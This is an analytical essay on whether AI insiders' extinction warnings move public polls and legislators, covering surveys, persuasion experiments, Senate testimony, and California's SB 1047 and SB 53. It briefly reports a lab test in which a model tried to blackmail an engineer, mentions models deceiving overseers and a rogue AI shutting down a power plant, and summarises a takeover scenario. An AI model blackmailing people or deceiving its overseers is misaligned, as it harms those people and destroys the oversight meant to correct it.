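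In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The suspicion Anthropic's employees faced in September was therefore a minority view. Even so, 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Support for a pause depended on the alternatives offered. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A politician could accurately cite one of these polls for a pause and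 another against it. Support for slower development and tighter rules is clearer, because 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards even if they delayed progress.

### Concern and salience

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, and it can be low even when concern is high. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

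Jain adds that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Since 27% of all voters thought extinction likely, about 2% thought so and also ranked AI as a top issue. So about a third of the voters who ranked AI highly expected extinction, not much more than the share among all voters. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded, but it suggests that many of the people who vote on AI are concerned about something else, perhaps their jobs or their electricity bills.

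YouGov's spring 2026 poll found a similar pattern, with 18% of respondents very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 63% about deepfakes.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that people can expect extinction without treating it as a top issue because the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives. A commenter in the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* compared this to climate change, saying that more than half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had seen no great surge. Some respondents may also be expressing a mood, and would put the odds of extinction much lower if they had to bet.

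It is unclear whether salience had risen by the November elections. No pollster appears to have repeated The Argument's question and published the results in time, and the September polls measured concern and support for rules, which were already high when salience was 6%. The best evidence is indirect and comes from opposition to data centres, which Common Dreams wrote in September had come to dominate the election season. In August, William Lawrence had won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan, partly by appealing to fears about data centres.

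AI was therefore probably more salient in November than in June, but concern about data centres may explain much of the increase. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre in March about three possible reasons, which did not include extinction, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Lawrence did take up the insiders' warnings after Coxon's post, and called for a pause on both AI models and data centres. A warning can reach voters through an issue they already care about, but a candidate who wins on electricity bills has no clear mandate to act on superintelligence.

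### The growing partisan gap

Fear of AI used to be unusually bipartisan. WIOD (2023), a Miami radio station, reported an August 2023 YouGov poll in which Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to think that AI could someday threaten the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found Democrats far more worried than Republicans. Because the questions in the table differ, the direction of the gap can be compared across rows, but its size can't.

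| Date | View of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Could someday threaten the human race | 75% | 78% |
| August 2025 | A top-three cause of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| Early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | Its risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The 2025 row is slightly misleading. Climate change was on the same list, and 56% of Democrats picked it, compared with 12% of Republicans. That left many Democrats with only two of their three choices for other issues, so they may have been as worried about AI as Republicans were.

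In YouGov's polls, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and held steady among conservatives. The rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the change would have been about 10 points even if each poll had included only 300 liberals. Democrats were already clearly more worried than Republicans by March 2026, months before Coxon resigned.

None of these polls explains the gap. Conservative concern has not fallen, although voters often follow their party's leader and President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI development as a national priority. Perhaps concern would have risen on both sides, but his reassurance offset the rise among conservatives. Liberals may also have become more hostile to the technology companies for other reasons.

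Republicans and Democrats are still much closer on AI risk than on most contested issues. In Public First's poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters. Data for Progress found that 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, even though a democratic socialist had put it forward. Republicans trail Democrats by more when pollsters ask about strong concern, which probably has more influence on how people vote.

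### How much of the rise came from the warnings

Most of the rise in public concern that pollsters have measured came before September 2026, so Coxon can't have caused it. Earlier warnings might have contributed, but so might many other things. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. In March, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reported that in June, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before, and that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described young people's concern as still rising in August. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

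The evidence for September is thinner. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure didn't rise between March and September, although that period included the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' July statement and Coxon's resignation. This is a real argument against a large effect. But the question is about day-to-day life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life worse. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September, so some kinds of worry may well have jumped.

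Even a clear jump in concern would be hard to attribute to the warnings alone, because OpenAI's new model and the news of AI break-ins had unsettled people shortly before. A poll finished on 7 September and repeated on the 10th would have ruled out some of these other causes, but nobody seems to have run one. The warnings probably contributed little to the rise in concern before the spring of 2026, and it is unknown how much they contributed to any change in September.

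Polling around the warnings of 2023 gives reason to doubt that such an effect would last. YouGov first polled on 3 April, just after the letter calling for a six-month pause, so the 46% it recorded may already include any alarm the letter caused. Support for the pause fell from 69% to 61% within about a week on identical wording, although only about a third of the second poll's 1,000 respondents saw that version. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement followed in May, yet concern was 3 points lower in November than in April, and it fell another 7 points over the following year.

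## What experiments show about which warnings persuade

Several researchers have tested on a small scale whether warnings change people's opinions. They ask people how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, show them an article, argument or talk chosen by the researchers, and ask again. No known poll compares opinion just before and after Jacob Coxon's post.

### Whether a warning changes people's estimates

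The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, showed news articles and videos to American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls in which a total of about 570 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. At the talk, Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics, questioned him.

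| Study | People | Average estimate of the risk | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | None |
| AI Impacts, largest poll | 500 | Rose by about 1.3 points | People who read an argument about music |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | None |

The two large rises call for caution because they come from the two studies without a comparison group. People who have just watched an alarming video can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and some would have given a different number the second time even without the video. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and one commenter on the study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated.

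AI Impacts' argument about music said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an argument changes people's minds. The real arguments were only slightly better than no argument at raising estimates. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, or about 100 people against 75. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

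When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, the effect reversed. Only 7 people raised their estimate, while 21 lowered it and 12 didn't change it. At Harvard, Kestin also raised objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. But Soares was there to answer them, and 29 people raised their estimate while 6 lowered it. Perhaps counterarguments lower people's estimates most when nobody replies to them, though the audiences were too different to be sure. This matters because real warnings also meet rebuttals, and the first long ones to Coxon came out within two days.

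The Harvard result has other problems. People chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of those surveyed already thought that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People answered by choosing a range, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, even though the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The most interesting finding is that 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

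Experts were also hard to persuade in a randomised study. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each of 111 AI researchers and engineers either one of three warnings or a news article that didn't mention extinction. He found no significant change in their views and suspects that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

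*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* provides the best evidence that reading a warning can change minds. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. All three articles raised perceived risk compared with the control group, and the fearful one raised it most. The hopeful article increased support for regulation most, apparently because it also made people think regulation would work. The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. An insider who wants a particular law may therefore do better by explaining how it would help than by adding to the alarm.

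### How long the effect lasts

Almost all of these measurements were taken minutes after the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied here, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4. Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares tested durability. National polls also suggest that the effects fade, since concern about extinction gradually fell in the year and a half after the warnings of spring 2023.

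People may also change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' attempts to persuade 14,779 people, measuring both attitudes and actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on actions, but the study found no evidence that these were correlated with their effects on attitudes. A conversation with a chatbot is quite unlike a resignation post. Even so, the finding makes it harder to infer political influence from studies that measure only opinion, because legislators hear mostly from people who act.

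### Extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

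This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose between them. But the ranking is relative, so it doesn't show whether any of the six themes would persuade people. The study also had no control group and didn't measure anyone's views beforehand, so the result doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers also recorded people's preferences rather than actions such as signing a petition. In their focus groups, people who were worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics.

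Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these explanations for AI. The explanation about death looks the weakest to me, because focus group participants talking about children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Unlike extinction, though, those cases involved specific people and families.

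Other evidence also suggests that concreteness matters more than the size of the danger. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about when AI companies should be held liable. Among voters nationally, 70% would hold a company liable if its AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69% if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Evidently, people didn't dismiss loss of control when the question described a specific failure. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia were given short stories about harms such as deepfakes and chemical weapons design. Every story raised concern, and the paper recommends using vivid ones.

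Dial tests provide the most direct comparison between an insider's judgement and a concrete event. Participants turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences they respond to well or badly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

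In July, the researchers used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, the researchers replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, many people had dismissed the future dangers as conjecture in July, but in August people on both sides found them plausible.

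Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, but groups like these are usually small. Suppose 20 conservatives heard each script, and 8 found the July version convincing and 13 the August one. That would be an increase of 25 percentage points, from 40% to 65%, with a margin of error of about 30 points. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so their opinions aren't independent. Focus groups are better for learning why a message works than for measuring how well it works.

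The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. They dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Those changes may account for some of the improvement. Still, the finding makes sense, because a listener who distrusts Altman has no reason to accept his opinion about the future but can still be alarmed by a break-in that his company has admitted.

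It also suggests that the warning people share most may not be the one that best persuades doubters. Coxon's thread mentioned the break-in only in passing, but it seems to have reached far more people than any account of the incident. Doubters also may not need to believe in catastrophe to support safety policies. In Engagious' July groups, people supported six such policies, including a kill switch and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks.

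### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the 2023 letters thought that warnings about extinction did harm. They argued that attention is limited, so talking about a speculative disaster draws it away from people whom AI is already hurting through biased decisions, deepfakes or misinformation. Some added that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their current products. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A *Washington Post* article made a similar case a week later.

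*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether such narratives distract people. The experiments involved 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each person was randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms in the first experiment, and how likely and how serious the harms would be in the second. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

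The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose too. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

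One result from the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Any distraction among individual readers therefore seems small or inconsistent.

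The experiments can't show whether warnings about extinction distract institutions from present harms. People rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, whereas a committee chair with one free hearing slot has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view. Testing that would mean counting hearings, bills and research grants on present harms before and after a big warning, and comparing the change with that for a subject the warning didn't address. Some politicians have used insiders' warnings to promote much broader rules, as Representative Gottheimer did in August 2026. That looks like the opposite of distraction, but a handful of cases can't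 show what committees would otherwise have done.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

Who gives a warning probably affects how persuasive it is. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, repeats the charge that warnings of extinction are good marketing, which gives listeners a reason to discount them when they come from the industry. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found, in a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, that people view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science is causing unintended consequences. This could help or hurt a lab researcher who goes public, since she belongs to the group people view less favourably but shares their concern about the consequences of its work.

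Many people also distrust reassurances about AI. In a March 2026 poll in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 67% of respondents distrusted leaders in government and technology who say AI won't cause widespread job losses. That doesn't mean people trust the same leaders when they give a warning.

The few experiments that vary a message's source have found that it makes surprisingly little difference to persuasion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to receive either no message or a positive or negative one about AI's effect on the environment, from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a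 journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference about AI-enabled fridges. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found in an experiment with 1,601 Americans that even telling people AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

Neither result transfers easily to whistleblowers. Most people have no strong reason to think a scientist or a journalist is lying about electricity use, but in September 2026 many people argued mainly about the motives of lab employees and chief executives.

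Studies of warnings about extinction only hint at how much the speaker matters, because they change the words along with the speaker. The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' polls. But it cited an expert estimate of perhaps 5% for the chance of extinction, and people had started with an average estimate of 24%, so it may have pulled them down towards the experts' figure. Field's readings included an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in 2024, and an excerpt from Stuart Russell, an academic who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Readers found Russell's more plausible, but the two texts made different arguments in different styles. Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names, so their figures reflect the words alone. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, while 32% agreed with the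 investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of having a lab employee as the speaker, or to test what makes an AI whistleblower credible. Isolating the speaker's effect wouldn't be hard. The text has to stay the same while the speaker changes, and the 2023 extinction statement allows this without deceiving anyone, because lab researchers, chief executives, academics and a member of Congress all signed it. Researchers could show the statement to five groups, naming one kind of signer to each of four groups and no signer to the fifth, while a sixth group read nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two speakers, they would need about 1,570 people per group, or 9,400 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

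A second experiment could use only current or former lab employees as speakers, and vary whether the speaker still works at the lab, has given up shares to speak, or has the public backing of colleagues. Coxon stood out on all three at once, which makes their separate effects hard to judge. Half of each group would read a judgement, such as a 10% chance of extinction, and the other half a description of a specific incident. The researchers would ask everyone to rank AI against other political issues, offer them a chance to write to their representative, and ask the same questions again a month later.

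## How insiders reach legislators directly

An insider can go to lawmakers without persuading the public first. She can testify under oath, write to them about a particular bill, brief them in private, or publish something they and their staff will read. Far fewer people hear her than heard Jacob Coxon, but some of them write laws and can ask her questions.

Insiders can tell legislators whether a lab followed its own safety rules before its last launch, and whether its staff thought the rules were any good. Legislators get plenty of other advice on AI, including from academics who explain how a model might deceive its overseers and lobbyists who explain what a clause would cost their clients, but these advisers usually don't know what happened inside the lab.

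### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing with four former technology insiders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the witnesses as William Saunders and Helen Toner, both formerly of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to control advanced models, and Toner had sat on its board.

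Saunders gave the senators a claim that an investigator could check. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and then fitted the safety work into the time left.

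Toner helped the senators see what was missing from Sam Altman's accurate but incomplete account of OpenAI's testing. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. She gave the example of Microsoft, which had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The press had already reported the release, and she told Hawley that her confidentiality obligations limited how much she could add.

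Many of the senators' questions had little to do with losing control of AI. John Kennedy asked whether chatbots should have to identify themselves, Amy Klobuchar asked about election deepfakes and payment for journalism, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy. Dick Durbin wondered whether the government understood the technology well enough to regulate it. Saunders did not give his estimate of the danger until near the end, when Blumenthal invited predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. He said he had thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years.

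Harris then told Blumenthal that the date might not matter much. Harris worried about elections and children, but he had found that researchers who feared extinction wanted almost the same policies, such as licensing and liability. Blumenthal agreed, and said that present abuses were reason enough to act. This is a sensible way to build a majority, but the overlap is partial. Deepfakes give legislators little reason to pause AI development or to restrict a model that a lab uses only internally. A legislator who adopts only the shared policies may leave out the ones that matter most to people like Saunders.

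It is hard to trace any law to the hearing. Saunders had asked for whistleblower protections that cover risks to society as well as lawbreaking, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would provide them. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn were among its first six sponsors, but Grassley had written to Altman about OpenAI's agreements a month before the hearing. Saunders had also asked for outside testing, and in September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for federal testing. But the two senators had been promoting an independent oversight body since 2023. The witnesses probably did more to strengthen the senators' existing plans than to give them new ones.

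### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Blumenthal had held a similar hearing three years earlier. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021, including company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that October she testified to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired.

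Four months later, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, as Blumenthal reminded the AI witnesses that September, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Haugen also testified in Britain and to the European Parliament, and both Britain and the EU passed major laws on online platforms within about two years. But they had published drafts of those laws before she went public, so at most she strengthened them or helped them pass.

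Haugen had advantages that the AI witnesses lacked. She brought documents, so senators could quote Facebook's own researchers instead of relying on her memory, and the harm was already happening to children. Even so, it took nearly three years to produce one vote in one chamber, so thin evidence can't be the only reason for the slow response to AI insiders. Blumenthal told the AI witnesses he feared Congress would repeat its mistake with social media and do "too little too late".

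### Letters about California's SB 1047

A letter about a pending bill reaches lawmakers when they have to decide. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill, saying that it preferred federal regulation.

Two former OpenAI employees answered the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both chambers that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They listed the release of GPT-4 in India, a security breach and the threats to departing employees' equity. They linked most of these incidents to published news stories, so they were using their experience inside the company to vouch for the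 reports more than revealing anything new.

They were also in a good position to rebut their old employer's case. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that most of the bill's requirements were things OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. OpenAI had said it might leave Europe over the AI Act but had stayed, so they saw no reason to believe that developers would leave California.

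The state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The letter had arrived only six days earlier and, given the wide margin, is unlikely to have decided the vote. A larger group wrote when only Newsom's decision remained. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test whether their models could cause severe harm, which was useful testimony because the signers included people who would have to do the testing.

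Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the US Chamber of Commerce and the mayor of San Francisco also opposed it. In September, Newsom told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", as ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported. He vetoed it on 29 September.

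In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected to the bill's design. He thought that regulating only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

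If Newsom meant this, the insiders had convinced him that the danger was real, which was the argument they were best placed to make. They did not persuade him on how to regulate the industry without driving it away, a question on which safety researchers have no special authority. He sought advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI scientist. Fortune (2024) noted that she had opposed the bill and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

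### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2025 Wiener revived the part of SB 1047 that mattered most directly to insiders by introducing SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes as largely a whistleblower bill for workers at AI labs. Some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. After Newsom's expert group published its report in June, Wiener added rules on transparency and incident reporting.

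Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The table compares the two bills, using an analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and, for the last row, the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

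| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
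| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million |
| Who may report a danger | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees responsible for safety risks |

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. Under SB 53, it is $1 million, regardless of the model's size.

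Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, using the same computing threshold, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It takes no more account than SB 1047 did of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. It is also harder to update, although Newsom had called adaptability critical. A state board could have changed which models SB 1047 covered, while under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. But SB 53 requires much less of the labs, and I think this mattered more to Newsom than his objection about size.

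Industry's influence is easier to document than the insiders'. The Assembly committee lists the cuts lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns", including an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 and an earlier revenue threshold of $100 million. Lawmakers rewrote the whistleblower section between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office wouldn't name the people involved. A year earlier, Harris had told the Senate that lobbyists in California got lawmakers to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute.

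The insiders' influence on SB 53 was probably strongest in the choice of subject. Wiener built the bill, his second attempt, around whistleblowers less than a year after OpenAI's exit agreements became news, and the whistleblower provisions survived in a narrower form. SB 53 also requires a published safety plan and penalizes misleading the public, both of which Saunders and Kokotajlo had praised in SB 1047. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as writing the labs' voluntary commitments into law, much as the two had described SB 1047. The insiders didn't get compulsory safeguards against severe harm, which the 120 employees had called reasonable, or the outside testing that Saunders had requested in the Senate.

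Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have mattered more than any letter from employees, because it showed that an AI company could accept the rules. But Anthropic had also cautiously supported SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

### A scenario that reached the vice president

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, an American lab uses AI to automate its own research, China races to keep up, and officials have to decide whether to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

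Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI gave *AI 2027* some credibility, but he didn't reveal any secrets in it. He told Lawfare that many plans prove unworkable once somebody spells out how they would be carried out, and that this applies equally to people who hope to muddle through. Writing a story requires deciding who knows what, and who can stop whom, at each point. But a vivid sequence of events can seem much more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). *AI 2027* is therefore more useful as a test of plans than as a forecast of every event in it.

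In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that they were in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance's answer is unusually direct evidence that an insider's work reached the top of a government, but it doesn't show that he accepted its conclusion. Readers can take the story as a warning about unsafe AI or about losing to China, and his answer leaned towards the second reading.

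*AI 2027* also reached legislative staff. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites it in a footnote on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. Lawmakers rely on such analyses when they vote, though few people will read the footnote. In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Unlike most insiders' warnings, the sequel offers officials a proposal for addressing the problem.

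### When the labs supply the warning

Insiders who speak for their employers also reach legislators. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, members questioned Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about the company's published research. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing could reduce such risks, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

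Clark could speak freely about these results because Anthropic had published them. thezvi complains that Clark kept backing away from the worst of what he knew. Clark had little freedom to say more, since he represented a company with business in Washington, and one member asked him about possible conflicts of interest because colleagues had worked for the Biden administration. A former employee has less to protect but can't bring the company's latest results to legislators.

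Many members at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April 2026 worried openly about AI companies' disclosures, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One came from Anthropic, which had recently announced that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that only selected customers could use it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether people in the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should fund safety research seriously.

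The guests were company executives, academics and policy experts, and the account mentions no whistleblower. Members of both parties were already discussing destruction five months before Coxon resigned. They also came with many other worries, including pornographic deepfakes, the energy AI uses and chatbots that handle government data. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules.

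### Briefing British parliamentarians

Private briefings let legislators ask basic questions without looking foolish in public, but they favour people who can get an appointment, which a researcher who has just resigned seldom can. Altman assured Blumenthal in the senator's office that OpenAI would have safeguards, and Rishi Sunak met three lab heads before the extinction statement came out.

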